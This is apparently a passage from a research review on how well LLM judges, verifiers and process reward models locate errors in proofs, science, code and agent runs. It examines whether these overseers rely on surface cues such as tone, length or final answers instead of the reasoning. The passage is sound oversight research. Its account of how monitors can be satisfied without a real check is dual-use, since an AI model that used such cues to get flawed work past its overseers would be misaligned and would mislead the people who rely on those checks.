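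Srivatsa and colleagues also found that whether a model could solve a problem was only weakly related to whether it located the error. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, which is specialized in solving problems, did worse on the grade-school solutions when it had the reference. When asked to correct a student's work, it often left the first error in place and invented later steps that led to the reference answer.

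But verifiers do not always work by solving the problem again. Pandit and colleagues had three models check their own solutions to olympiad-level problems and found that each model labeled steps correctly more often than it had written them correctly. If the models had just approved everything, the two rates would have been equal. They must therefore have caught some of their own errors, whereas solving the problem again would tend to repeat them.

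In another example from *Variation in Verification*, Qwen2.5-72B calculated the right answer to a question about prime numbers while rejecting a weak model's self-contradictory solution. It then accepted a tidy but wrong solution to the same problem from GPT-4o, repeating GPT-4o's mistaken claim that both numbers had to be odd. The same verifier rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. These rates are consistent with strong models making errors that are themselves harder to see, and also with verifiers treating a coherent presentation as a sign of correctness.

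One simple check is to ask the overseer to solve the problems itself. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes an expensive judge that praised a bug in a task it solved only once in three attempts, while a cheaper judge that solved the task every time did not. Three attempts are very few, but the method is easy to scale up. A sharper test uses solutions that reach the right final answer through a flawed step, or pairs of solutions with the same final answer. An overseer that only matches answers will accept the flawed solution and choose at random between the pair, whereas one that uses cues will still have a preference.

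### Disputed locations

Some steps scored as misses may be reasonable alternatives to the labelled step. Besides the annotator disagreements described earlier, Tang and colleagues found many cases where either of two neighbouring steps could count as the error. In a problem about remainders, for example, one step states a wrong pattern and the next applies it. They therefore gave a critic credit for choosing the labelled step or one next to it.

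This tolerance makes guessing easier. With ten steps and an error equally likely at each, a random guess now succeeds 28% of the time instead of 10%. In the worked example, localization accuracy would have to rise from 48% to more than 58% before one could attribute any of the gap to disputed labels.

Srivatsa and colleagues found that when models missed the labeled step, whether they named an earlier or later one depended on the type of error. When a student had misunderstood the question, models tended to name a step well after the labeled one. This could be because a misreading doesn't show until the student uses it in a calculation.

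Replacing annotators with a mechanical definition does not settle which step failed either. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) had models restart from different points in their own wrong solutions and measured how often they still reached the right answer. The failing step could be defined as the first step with the lowest success rate, or as the first step after which the rate never again exceeds 10%. The two definitions rarely gave the same step. Under the second, which Subhnil and colleagues used, more than half of the wrong solutions had no failing step partway through, because the model had almost no chance of success even at the start. In others, the model could still have recovered at every point tested.

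If disputed labels explain a gap, then when the overseer misses the labeled step, its choices should cluster near that step or on steps that inherit the error. Experts who see the overseer's choice without the official label should also accept it fairly often. There is no reason to expect either result if the overseer is relying on surface cues.

### When locating is simply harder

Even an ideal checker with noisy information will usually score lower on finding the faulty step among ten than on choosing between two solutions, but noise alone explains less of that difference than one might expect.

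A hypothetical checker examines each of a solution's ten steps separately, flagging the faulty step 80% of the time and each sound step 10% of the time. Its best strategy is to reject the solution with more flags and name one of the flagged steps. It would then choose correctly in about 69% of pairs and name the faulty step in about 53% of flawed solutions. The guessing model in the previous section predicts that an overseer that chooses this well would name the faulty step only 45% of the time. So although the checker's two scores differ, it has no localization gap once they are corrected for chance.

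A corrected gap does appear when the evidence of an error doesn't point to a particular step. For example, substituting a solution's answer back into the original equation can prove the answer wrong without showing which step is wrong. If an overseer detects an error in 70% of flawed solutions but can only narrow it down to three steps, it will still choose correctly in 85% of pairs. However, it will name the right step only about 26% of the time, compared with a predicted 73%.

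Hidden states may contain this kind of diffuse evidence. Probes that Subhnil and colleagues trained on two small Qwen3 models detected wrong final answers with an AUROC of 0.81, but no single probe located the failing step better than a simple rule that predicts a late step from the length of the reasoning. A probe trained specifically to locate that step did worse than the rule in all ten runs on the smaller model, although an average of five such probes beat the rule in one of two set-ups. Locating the failing step is hard partly because its definition depends on what the model could still achieve later, which a probe may be unable to determine from the earlier steps alone.

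This result weakens the case for unexpressed detection, since it suggests that a model's activations can indicate an error without indicating where it is. But it does not rule out cues, because a classifier that used only text features, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.78, almost as well as the probes.

Making the two tasks more alike could help separate difficulty from reliance on cues. A test could show the overseer a flawed solution with two steps marked and ask which one is wrong, so that guessing would be right half the time in both tasks. If the overseer then located the error about as accurately as it chose the correct solution, the number of possible locations would explain much of the gap. An overseer that chooses between whole solutions by their length or tone should stay near 50% at locating the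 error, provided that the faulty and sound steps do not differ in those features.

### The right step without the right reason

An overseer can also identify the faulty step without understanding the mistake. Tang and colleagues give three examples in which a critic identified the step that human annotators had marked. In a problem about handshakes, it misunderstood the graph theory and changed the answer to 22 when the true answer was 12. In a geometry problem, it contradicted itself and missed the solution's error in applying the Pythagorean theorem to perpendicular medians. In the third, it misunderstood how to sum a finite geometric series and arrived at 2047/2048, which was also wrong.

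Because of such cases, they counted an error as identified only if the critic also supplied a correction that led to a valid solution. This requirement seems to lower scores substantially. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68.9 under it on the grade-school part of *ProcessBench* and 20.0 on the hardest part, Omni-MATH. Zhou and colleagues report 75.2 and 51.8 for the same model under the usual rule, which requires the critic only to locate the wrong step. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed, though the one-step tolerance should, if anything, have raised the scores under the stricter rule.

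Not all of that drop reflects a lack of understanding. As with *RealCritic*, a critic may find the error but be unable to repair it, or it may reach a correct solution without understanding the error. The first possibility would explain why the drop is so much larger on Omni-MATH. Asking the critic to explain the original mistake as well would help with the second. Without a requirement like this, lucky or habitual choices of location raise localization accuracy and can hide a reliance on cues, so an overseer with a small gap may still be using shortcuts.

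All the rival explanations for a large gap predict that the verdict will stay the same when surface cues change but the flaw does not. The cue-swap experiments described later test this prediction, and the table gives further tests to distinguish the explanations from one another.

| Explanation | Test | Result expected from this explanation | Result expected from surface cues |
|---|---|---|---|
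| The overseer detects the error but does not name it | Repair the error and leave everything else alone | The negative verdict disappears | The negative verdict remains |
| It solves the problem and compares answers | Offer two solutions with the same final answer, one of them flawed | It chooses at random | It prefers the one with the favoured cue |
| The labeled location is disputable | Show experts the overseer's choice without the label | They often accept it | They seldom accept it |
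| Locating is harder than choosing | Mark two steps and ask which is wrong | Accuracy approaches selection accuracy | Accuracy stays near 50% |
| It names the right step without understanding the mistake | Ask for an explanation and a working correction | One or both fail | No clear prediction |

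## LLM judges tested on solutions with known errors

When experts have marked where and why each solution fails, researchers can check both a judge's verdict and whether the error it names in the same case is the one the experts marked. The solutions can be ordinary model outputs, so this is the most direct way to look for a localization gap on natural mistakes.

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a flawed proof that the circle is the shortest curve enclosing a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions for the direction perpendicular to the curve, which is easy to repair. The fatal error is in step 9, which concludes that the circle is shortest when the argument has shown only that a shortest curve, if one exists, must be a circle. A judge that rejected the proof because of the signs alone would give the right verdict but miss the fatal error.

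### Fatal and recoverable errors in proofs

The benchmark has 888 model-written proofs of problems from undergraduate courses, doctoral qualifying exams and similar sources. In each proof, experts with doctoral-level training marked the first error that breaks the overall argument (a fatal error) and any earlier errors that a small correction would fix (recoverable errors). Kong and colleagues chose this over marking only the first error because model-written proofs often contain minor slips before the fatal error.

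They also had a model check each candidate proof several times, and favoured proofs on which its verdicts varied, so the scores don't estimate how well judges do on ordinary proofs. But the problems require a proof or a complete argument, so a judge can rarely reach its verdict by comparing final answers. That removes one of the main rival explanations for a gap.

Eleven models judged the proofs without a reference solution. A meta-verifier, the open model gpt-oss-120b, then compared each judge's objections with the experts' annotations. Its grades matched human experts' grades 96.7% of the time. Valid proofs provide another check because they contain no error to name, so a judge's score with reasons should equal its score for the verdict alone. The two scores were within 0.2 points of each other for ten of the eleven judges.

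The judges rejected 57.5% of invalid proofs on average. Requiring a sound reason for each rejection lowered this score by 12.3 points. For GPT-5.5-xhigh, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting, the score fell from 73.3 to 55.1, a drop of about a quarter.

The meta-verifier gives partial credit, so losing a quarter of the credit doesn't mean that a quarter of those rejections had the wrong reason. A rejection earns 1 if the judge found every relevant error without a significant false alarm, 0.75 if it found the fatal error but missed a lesser one or added a few false objections, and 0.5 if it rejected the proof without finding the fatal error. GPT-5.5-xhigh could have lost a quarter of its credit by finding the fatal error but earning only 0.75 nearly every time, or by missing the fatal error in half of its rejections and earning 1 on the rest. The share of its correct rejections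 that missed the fatal error is therefore somewhere between zero and about 50%.

Some such cases would occur even without a localization gap, because GPT-5.5-xhigh also rejected 21% of the valid proofs. If it rejected 21% of the invalid proofs whose error it had missed, those cases would make up about 10% of its correct rejections. That is well within the possible range, so the scores don't establish whether this judge has a gap after correction for chance. The number of rejections at each credit level would largely settle the question.

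The limits are tighter for some other judges. GPT-5.5 at a lower reasoning setting lost slightly more than a quarter of the credit for its correct rejections, which is possible only if at least 9% of them earned the lowest grade. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 37.9% of invalid proofs and lost 8% of the credit for those rejections, so at most about 15% of them missed the main error. It was much worse than GPT-5.5-xhigh at detecting invalid proofs, but its reasons for rejecting them were better, perhaps because it objected mainly to obvious errors.

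Kong and colleagues also classified the errors that judges missed. GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 112 invalid proofs. In 51 of them, the missed error was an unjustified leap, where the proof asserts something without the argument it needs. Another 15 contained a faulty calculation, and 14 contained an incomplete argument, such as a missing case. The weaker Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted 251 invalid proofs, including 100 with an unjustified leap and 45 with an incomplete argument.

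To catch a leap or a missing case, a judge has to notice that something is absent, which fluent writing could easily hide. But these figures are shares of the missed errors, not rates at which judges miss each type, and leaps may be the most common flaw in the set. Some of the accepted proofs also had little wrong with them. The benchmark counts a proof as invalid even if all its errors are recoverable, and in 11 of the 112 the missed defect was a reference to the wrong earlier step. A judge might have noticed that and reasonably accepted the proof anyway.

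GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example by treating the omission of a routine step as a serious gap. This suggests that it might also reject some invalid proofs over harmless omissions, reaching the correct verdict without locating the error. Such verdicts would be unrelated to length or a confident tone.

Some evidence also suggests that mathematical ability matters. On 31 of the doctoral-level problems, models that wrote better proofs tended to score higher at rejecting invalid ones with sound reasons, with a rank correlation of 0.78. With only eleven models, this is suggestive at most, and it doesn't rule out the use of surface cues, since a judge can still use them when the mathematics is beyond its ability.

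### Science, medicine, law, code and Lojban

Recchia and colleagues built the *FindTheFlaws* datasets from solutions in several fields, not just proofs, and experts marked the errors. A judge labels each solution as correct or flawed and describes any error it finds. A Claude model then decides whether the description matches the expert's.

GPQA Diamond Plus is a set of 191 graduate-level science questions, each with a correct solution and a deliberately flawed one. In Recchia and colleagues' tests on this set from early 2025, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical verdict scores of 0.69, 0.70 and 0.70. But GPT-4o identified the first error in only 41% of flawed solutions, compared with 62% for o3-mini and 65% for Claude. The researchers concluded that recognizing that a solution contains an error and identifying the error are different abilities.

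The verdict scores here are F1 scores, which combine the share of correct solutions that the judge labels correct with the share of solutions it labels correct that really are. F1 therefore depends partly on how the judge treats correct solutions, whereas the score for naming errors depends only on flawed ones. It is fairer to compare the error-naming score with the share of flawed solutions that the judge flagged, which was 75% for GPT-4o, 96% for o3-mini and 92% for Claude.

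So GPT-4o often failed to name the error because it had accepted the solution as correct. When it did flag a flawed solution, it named the right error at most 55% of the time, compared with at most 65% for o3-mini and 71% for Claude. More than half of its shortfall against o3-mini comes from accepting flawed solutions, and the rest is small enough to be chance. Its shortfall against Claude is less likely to be chance.

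The table shows the same comparison for other datasets. Each cell gives the percentage of flawed items the judge flagged, followed by the percentage whose error it named correctly.

| Dataset | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond Plus (science) | 75 / 41 | 96 / 62 | not tested |
| Modified TheoremQA (mostly mathematics) | 82 / 52 | 99 / 75 | not tested |
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | 48 / 30 | 78 / 66 | 44 / 34 |
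| Meta Python650 (arguments about code) | 65 / 45 | 87 / 60 | 92 / 60 |
| CELS Lojban (grammar) | 75 / 53 | 90 / 72 | 87 / 87 |
| CELS Surgery | 77 / 75 | 85 / 82 | 90 / 85 |
| CELS Law | 56 / 54 | 49 / 46 | 82 / 59 |

These differences need to be corrected for how often each judge objects to correct solutions. On the science questions, o3-mini called 45% of the correct solutions flawed. If it objects whenever it finds an error and otherwise objects at that 45% rate, it must have found the error in about 92% of flawed solutions to flag 96% of them. It named the error in 62%, which leaves a gap of 31 points. The same calculation gives a gap of 21 points for GPT-4o. The correction therefore leaves o3-mini with the larger gap, although GPT-4o had looked like the clearest case of a judge that flags flawed solutions without locating the error.

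Much of this gap may come from disagreement about which step is the first error. To estimate a ceiling, Recchia and colleagues showed o3 both solutions, told it which was flawed, and asked for the first error. Its answer matched that of the expert who had written or approved the flawed solution in 79% of cases. If we scale the expected scores down by that ceiling, the gap shrinks to about 11 points for o3-mini, 8 for GPT-4o and 2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each judge's score for naming errors has a margin of error of about 7 points, so little of the gap is left to explain for Claude and only a moderate amount for o3-mini.

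The remainder need not come from surface cues. The flawed solutions in this set were meant to end in wrong answers, so a judge could detect those answers by solving the problem itself.

### Where the gap is small or absent

Modified TheoremQA contains 95 problems, each with a correct solution and a version into which GPT-4 inserted an error. In the final published tests, which added newer models, the best verdict score was an F1 of 0.872 and the best score for naming errors was 87.4%. These scores are close partly by coincidence, since they measure different things. o3-mini, for example, flagged 99% of the flawed solutions but named the error in only 75%. Still, 87.4% is high, given that o3 reached only 90.5% when it could see both solutions. The best judge on this set therefore had very little room for a gap between flagging errors and naming them.

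The sets on surgery and law show small gaps even for the older models. In both, a judge labels every sentence of an argument and explains what is wrong with each one it flags. On surgery, all five models from early 2025 named the expert's error almost as often as they flagged a flawed sentence, with gaps of less than four points. The same was true on law for every model except Llama 3.3 70B, which had a gap of ten points.

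The format is probably part of the reason judges often explained the fault after flagging a sentence. Once a judge has flagged a sentence, it has the location and only needs to say what is wrong, and a single sentence offers few alternatives. This supports the explanation that locating an error in a long solution is harder than detecting one. A judge that flagged sentences by their style also probably could not have explained the fault so often.

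The test on Lojban, a constructed language with a formal grammar, has the same format but a much larger gap. The five models correctly explained the flaws 19 to 36 percentage points less often than they flagged the flawed sentences. The difficulty of locating the error doesn't explain this gap well, because the judge already had the sentence. Disagreement among experts doesn't either, because a human expert flagged 87% of the flawed sentences and correctly explained 87%, though on a sample of only 98.

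Each pair of arguments defended opposite answers about which of two sentences was grammatical. A judge could work out which answer was wrong and mark most of the sentences defending it as flawed, without identifying the rule each one got wrong. It might also detect grammatical errors reliably without being able to explain them. Either way, the gap has since closed for the best model, which matched the expert by explaining 86.6% of the flawed sentences in the final published tests.

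### When the experts have a gap too

In Meta Python650, a judge evaluates an argument about whether a program works. Human programmers rejected 92% of the arguments with a wrong conclusion, but named the same problem as another programmer in only 60%. This 32-point gap is larger than o3-mini's 27-point gap, but it probably doesn't show that the programmers were judging by tone.

A bad argument about code often contains several false statements, but Recchia and colleagues compared each description of an error with only one annotator's. They warn that the models' lower scores for naming errors may reflect how hard it is to get consistent descriptions from anyone. Agreement was also low on the medical questions. The two clinicians who reviewed each one gave the same answer on only 52% of the test questions, and an outside clinician who served as the human baseline identified the marked error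 in 34% of flawed solutions.

The best models in the final tests outperformed the people, naming the error in 77% of the arguments about code and 80% of the medical solutions, so the human scores are probably not the highest achievable. However, a Claude model judged whether each description matched the known error, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour certain styles of explanation. If it accepts models' wording more readily than people's, part of the models' advantage is an artefact of the grading.

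A judge's gap between choosing correctly and locating the error is therefore informative only when compared with the experts' gap on the same set. On Lojban, the models had a large gap and the experts had none, which is good evidence that the models lacked something. The evidence is weak for the code arguments, because both the models and the experts had a large gap.

### Arguments that are themselves right for the wrong reasons

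One subset of the code data tests judges on arguments that reach the right label through a faulty diagnosis. A program in the dataset is supposed to print the three highest of ten mountains, but it skips a height equal to the one before it, so it prints too few when there is a tie. An argument that the program fails because it sorts the heights in the wrong order would reach the right conclusion but misidentify the error. A judge that checked only the conclusion would accept it.

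Recchia and colleagues had judges look for the error in 314 flawed arguments that reached the right conclusion. The best model found it in 40.1% of them, about half its rate on arguments with a wrong conclusion, and the human baseline was 26.4%. The researchers reviewed common failures and found that both models and annotators had often missed subtle errors in these arguments. This suggests that a wrong conclusion helps a judge find the error, either by prompting a closer look or by ruling out some possible mistakes.

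The human figure is low partly because of how Recchia and colleagues calculated it. In most cases only one of the two annotators had found a flaw. The researchers used that annotator's comment as the correct answer and the other's as the baseline, so the baseline often came from someone who had seen nothing wrong. Some of the marked flaws may also be minor points that reasonable programmers would disagree about, which would lower the models' scores too. The drop from wrong conclusions to right ones is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

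Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tried something similar without expert labels. They asked ten models to write a correct answer with a flawed rationale, then had each model judge its own response. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' judgments averaged 0.58, compared with 0.66 when the task was to write a correct answer with a sound rationale, so flawed rationales were not much harder for them. A model may also have failed to write a flawed rationale, in which case its later disagreement was not a mistake.

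### Tool-using agents

Agents that use search engines, command lines or customer-service tools leave a record of steps that a judge can check in much the same way. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 such runs with 8,509 steps in total. Annotators marked each step as correct, neutral or incorrect. A neutral step might be a reasonable search that found nothing useful. After an error, the steps that depended on it also counted as incorrect until the agent corrected it.

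The best of the 20 judges, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning mode on, labeled 81.6% of steps correctly and identified the first incorrect step in 65.8% of runs. Fan and colleagues suggest, perhaps correctly, that the root cause of a failure is harder to recognize than the later errors it causes. The 16-point difference is not a localization gap in the sense used so far, because neither figure measures verdicts on whole runs.

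The first-error score would tend to be lower in any case, because a judge has to avoid every false alarm before the error and then catch the error itself. If its mistakes were independent, a judge that was right on 81.6% of steps would label every step of an eight-step run correctly only about 20% of the time.

Another rule has the opposite effect. It rewards leniency by counting a run without errors as a success if the judge flags nothing. This probably explains why the weakest judge, Llama 3.2 3B, scored higher on first errors (37.5%) than on steps (35.3%). In two of the four task sources, many runs also went wrong at the first step, so always naming step 1 might score fairly well there.

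Across the 20 judges, accuracy on steps correlated at 0.81 with accuracy on whether the whole run succeeded. Outcome accuracy is therefore a good but incomplete guide to how accurately a judge labels steps. Some Llama and Qwen models that were right about the outcome equally often, around 57% of the time, differed markedly in how well they labeled steps.

The best judge also has little room to improve on these labels. The original annotators had seen suggestions from three language models, so Fan and colleagues had a separate group label 100 of the runs without seeing the suggestions. The new labels agreed with the old ones on 84% of steps, only slightly more than the best judge's 81.6%.

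### Newer judges

Two studies from the second half of 2026 test more recent models. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 either to declare a proof correct or to name its first wrong step. It was exactly right on 72.3% of 350 olympiad-style problems and 75.0% of 200 university-level ones. This score counts accepting a flawed proof and rejecting it at the wrong step as the same failure, so it alone doesn't show how often the model rejected a flawed proof without locating the error.

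They then built a procedure in which the same model, GPT-5.4, splits the proof into small inferences, picks out the suspicious ones and translates them into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A further check tests whether each translation keeps the meaning of the original step. With this evidence, accuracy rose to 81.4% and 84.5%. The model and the labels were unchanged, so disputed labels can't explain the gain of about nine points. GPT-5.4 had missed errors that it could help find when it had to check the proof piece by piece.

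The procedure needs small inferences because a formal prover can also be right without locating the error. If a proof goes from *a* to *b* and then from *b* to *c*, a strong prover may derive *c* from *a* by a different route, without detecting that the step to *b* is false. Tone and length don't affect the prover, but it tests whether *c* follows from *a* by any route, which is a broader question than whether the written argument is valid. A judge does much the same when it solves the problem itself.

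*DATUM* (Wang, 2026) tests the newest judges, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and three smaller models, on spatial reasoning. The test set is 585 answers that GPT-4o wrote about distances, directions, routes and the like, of which 158 were wrong. LLM judges and several related methods detected the wrong answers with F1 scores between 0.44 and 0.81. A purpose-built system that checks each step by fixed rules scored 0.95 on the 87% of cases it could decide. Wang ran the models with their hidden reasoning off by default, so the figures probably understate what they can do.

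Wang also tested whether the error reports helped a model correct its answers. The model fixed 103 of 124 wrong conclusions with reports from the purpose-built system, and 72 to 84 with reports from the alternatives. The difference seems likely to come from the more precise reports, but as with *RealCritic*, the model might have fixed some of the answers without any report.

One question asks for the direction of the Little Mermaid statue from Copenhagen's central station, and the answer depends on what "direction" means. By compass bearing, the statue is 44 degrees east of north, just inside the northern quarter. But if direction is decided by whether latitude or longitude differs by more degrees, the statue lies to the east. The LLM judges disagreed about whether "north" was correct, and none noticed the ambiguity.

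### Cues that nobody controlled

This design's strength is that it can use natural errors. Models made the mistakes in the proofs and medical solutions without being asked to, which avoids the worry that planted errors are unusually easy to detect. Researchers without such labels have to plant errors, as Hu and colleagues did when they evaluated a method for auditing reasoning about code. If a judge's verdicts are more accurate than the errors it names can explain, and experts show no such gap on the same material, the labels are unlikely to be the cause.

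But natural solutions differ in many ways besides correctness. GPT-4 drafted both the correct and the flawed solutions in the science set, and Recchia and colleagues report that experts then changed 165 of 198 flawed drafts but only 45 of the 191 correct ones that were used. A judge could therefore do better than chance by treating signs of human editing as signs of an error. Of the 222 medical solutions, 160 were flawed, so a judge that called every solution flawed would be right 72% of the time.

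The proofs may also contain a cue that lets a judge reject flawed ones without finding the error. The prompt that Kong and colleagues used for writing proofs told the model to say so clearly if it was unsure of a step. If the proofs in the verification set came from the same prompt, a judge could reject those that admit doubt and would often be right. An admission of doubt could also help a judge find the error by suggesting where to look.

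In cases where a judge rejected a proof but missed the error, researchers could check whether the rejections correlate with features such as admitted doubt. Even a strong correlation would not show that the feature caused the rejections, because proofs that admit doubt may also contain more obvious errors. To find out whether the judge relied on a feature, researchers would have to change that feature and leave the error as it was.

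## Reward models: what their scores and reasons track

Researchers can ask an LLM judge what is wrong with a solution, but many reward models return only a number. For those models, the nearest equivalent is to feed them the solution piece by piece and look for where the score drops.

The scores that ordinary reward models give partway through an answer are a poor guide to where an error is. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained seven such models on the same pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The models scored the chosen answer higher 83.9% to 93.5% of the time when given both answers in full, but only 48.0% to 60.1% of the time when given the first half of each, where chance is 50%. In one example, an answer listed the Fibonacci numbers with a 10 in place of the 8, and an ordinary model's score fluctuated throughout the list.

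This doesn't show that the models chose without detecting errors, because their training adjusts only the score after the last word, and earlier scores need not mean anything. Nikulkov added two terms to the training objective, one that pulls each intermediate score toward the final one and one that penalizes jumps in score between neighbouring words. The largest model's accuracy at the halfway point rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, and its accuracy at the end did not fall. On the Fibonacci list, the score of a model trained this way fell sharply at the wrong number.

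The new scores estimate how well the answer will turn out, given its beginning. They fall when its prospects get worse, which is still not quite the same thing as an error. A version trained on mathematics, with labels only for final answers, had an F1 score of 44.9 on *ProcessBench*. F1 here is the harmonic mean of how often a model identifies the exact first wrong step in flawed solutions and how often it accepts correct ones. A much larger model trained on step labels scored 78.3.

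### How one step decides the choice

A process reward model scores every step, which makes it easier to locate an error. Zheng and colleagues take the first step that the model classifies as wrong. If a model gives only a number for each step, they use the cut-off that gives the best F1 on the grade-school problems.

Choosing between whole solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into one number, usually by multiplying them or taking the lowest. *SCAN* (2025) takes the lowest, while *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies for some models and takes the lowest for others. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and another has 0.7 on all four steps. The first has the higher average, but its one bad step makes it lose under both methods. Its product is 0.15 compared with 0.24 for the second, and its lowest score is 0.2 compared with 0.7.

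In principle, scoring a solution by its worst step makes choosing the right solution depend on locating the error. A simple way to check what drives the choice is to see where the lowest score falls.

### The process-to-outcome shift

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (January 2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team checked which step of a solution process reward models score lowest. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write eight solutions to each problem, then had several open process reward models score the steps. Four of the reward models gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. The share was much lower for two models that the team had trained itself. Zhang and colleagues call the pattern a process-to-outcome shift, meaning that models meant to judge the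 reasoning had come to judge mainly the result.

For comparison, solutions in *ProcessBench* average five to nine steps, so if the lowest score fell on a random step, it would be the last step roughly 10% to 20% of the time.

The table shows that how well a model chooses solutions is a poor guide to how well it finds errors. The first four models are those with the shift. Best-of-8 accuracy is averaged over seven sets of problems. For the 521 *ProcessBench* solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed step, the last column gives the percentage in which the model found that step.

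| Model | Best-of-8 accuracy | *ProcessBench* F1 | Error found despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 64.2 | 31.5 | 14 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 64.8 | 42.1 | 17 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 61.6 | 31.2 | 21 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 62.0 | 31.3 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 64.9 | 56.5 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6 | 73.5 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3 | 78.3 | 66 |
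| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (scores whole solutions) | 68.9 | 38.9 | not reported |
| Majority vote | 66.2 | not applicable | not applicable |

Skywork-PRM-7B and the model trained on PRM800K, a set of human step labels, chose equally well, but their F1 scores differ by 14 points. The contrast is larger between the two 72-billion-parameter models. The one that scores whole solutions chose almost as well as the best process reward model but had half its F1. But it was at a disadvantage on *ProcessBench* because it had to score unfinished solutions, which it was not built to do.

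Best-of-8 is also a weak test of whether a model evaluates the reasoning. A majority vote on the final answer, which ignores the reasoning, beat all four models with the shift by a few points, so "good at choosing" here means only that a model came close to the majority vote. Because the test counts only final answers, a model can lose points for correctly giving a low score to a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

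Zhang and colleagues also trained the same base model on three kinds of step labels. It scored 64.9 on best-of-8 and 56.5 on *ProcessBench* with human labels, 65.3 and 46.5 with labels from an LLM judge, and 65.9 and 40.1 with Monte Carlo labels. For Monte Carlo labels, a model finishes the solution eight times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. The three kinds of labels rank in opposite order on the two tests. The best-of-8 differences are only about a point, so the reversal may be partly chance, but the 16-point spread on *ProcessBench* is much less likely to be chance.

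### Judging the answer, or predicting it?

The shift could also come from the training labels, even if the model neither relies on surface cues nor neglects the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues point out that a Monte Carlo label measures whether the solution can still succeed, not whether the step is valid. A model trained on such labels learns to predict success, so its score on a failing solution should sink as the failure becomes certain and be lowest at the end. Majority voting solved about 66% of the problems, so probably a third or more of the individual solutions were wrong, which could account for much of the 40%. If this is right, the lowest score should fall on the last step mainly in wrong solutions. Publishing the share separately for right and wrong solutions would test that.

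Two other results fit this explanation. The model trained on Monte Carlo labels accepted only 54% of the correct solutions to the hardest problems, compared with 86% for the model trained on human labels. A model that predicts success would give low scores on hard problems even when every step so far was sound. Models trained on Monte Carlo labels were also best at choosing solutions when only the last step's score counted, while the opposite was true of models trained on the other two kinds of labels.

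The published figures for flawed solutions with right and wrong final answers can also be compared, if both sets use the same scoring. On competition problems from the MATH dataset, Skywork-PRM-7B found the first wrong step in 47% of flawed solutions with a wrong answer and 27% of those with a right one. The other three models with the shift also did worse when the answer was right, by 6 to 10 percentage points. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B found the first wrong step 68% of the time in both cases.

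The right answer cannot have affected the four models' scores for earlier steps, because language models of this type read from left to right. A better explanation is that an error barely lowers a solution's chance of success if the solution can still reach the right answer, so a score that predicts success hardly moves. Such errors may also be harder to detect. On olympiad problems, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's rate fell too, from 58% to 48%.

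A process reward model that predicts success has learned something other than what its name suggests, but success is not a surface cue like length or formatting. The table therefore shows that a model can be good at choosing correct answers and poor at locating errors, but not that it relies on surface cues. The table also doesn't establish what caused the shift. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to developers' habit of tuning process reward models for best-of-n, but they did not tune a model that way and check whether its lowest scores moved to the end.

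Later work replicates the models' poor performance at locating errors better than it replicates the shift. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), a process reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels averaged 27.7 on *ProcessBench*, close to the 28.9 that Zhang and colleagues got with a public set of such labels.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, deleted parts of the input. When a 7-billion-parameter Skywork model chose among 16 solutions, average accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 64.4% for a single solution without selection. Hiding the question from the model lowered accuracy only to 67.2%. Hiding the second half of each solution lowered it to 64.5%, which removed nearly all the benefit of selection.

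This result would be expected if the choice depended on the final answer, but the deletion also left every solution unfinished, and the experiment was designed to use the score of the last remaining step. When a smaller Skywork model was given the final answer without any of the steps, its scores changed more than under any other deletion. So the steps do affect these models' scores in some way.

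Reward models seem to use the question more than Xu and colleagues suggest when they conclude that the models check a solution's internal consistency and largely disregard the question. When they attached the wrong question to solutions by a small Llama model, choosing among eight gave 23% to 24% accuracy, slightly worse than not choosing at all, compared with 33% to 35% with the right question. Hiding the question lowered accuracy by only two to three points, perhaps because a solution usually repeats the information it needs. Detecting that the numbers in a solution don't match the question is a shallow but legitimate way for a model to use the question.

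### Looking inside the score

Since a score gives no reasons, some researchers have tried to work out from a reward model's internal activity what it responds to. In a typical reward model, the last operation is a weighted sum. If h is the list of numbers that represents the answer inside the model, the score is

r = w · h + b

where w and b are fixed after training. Each layer adds its own contribution to h, so the score splits exactly into one share per component. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for such analyses, computed these shares for two widely used reward models on about 695 pairs of answers each.

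Nadaf then tested whether components with larger shares of the score also have larger causal effects on it. Nadaf replaced a component's activity on one answer with its activity on the other answer in the pair and measured how much the score changed. The rank correlation between share and effect was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other, whereas close agreement would give a value near 1. A large share is therefore poor evidence that a component drives the model's preference. Nadaf suggests that other components may compensate when one changes.

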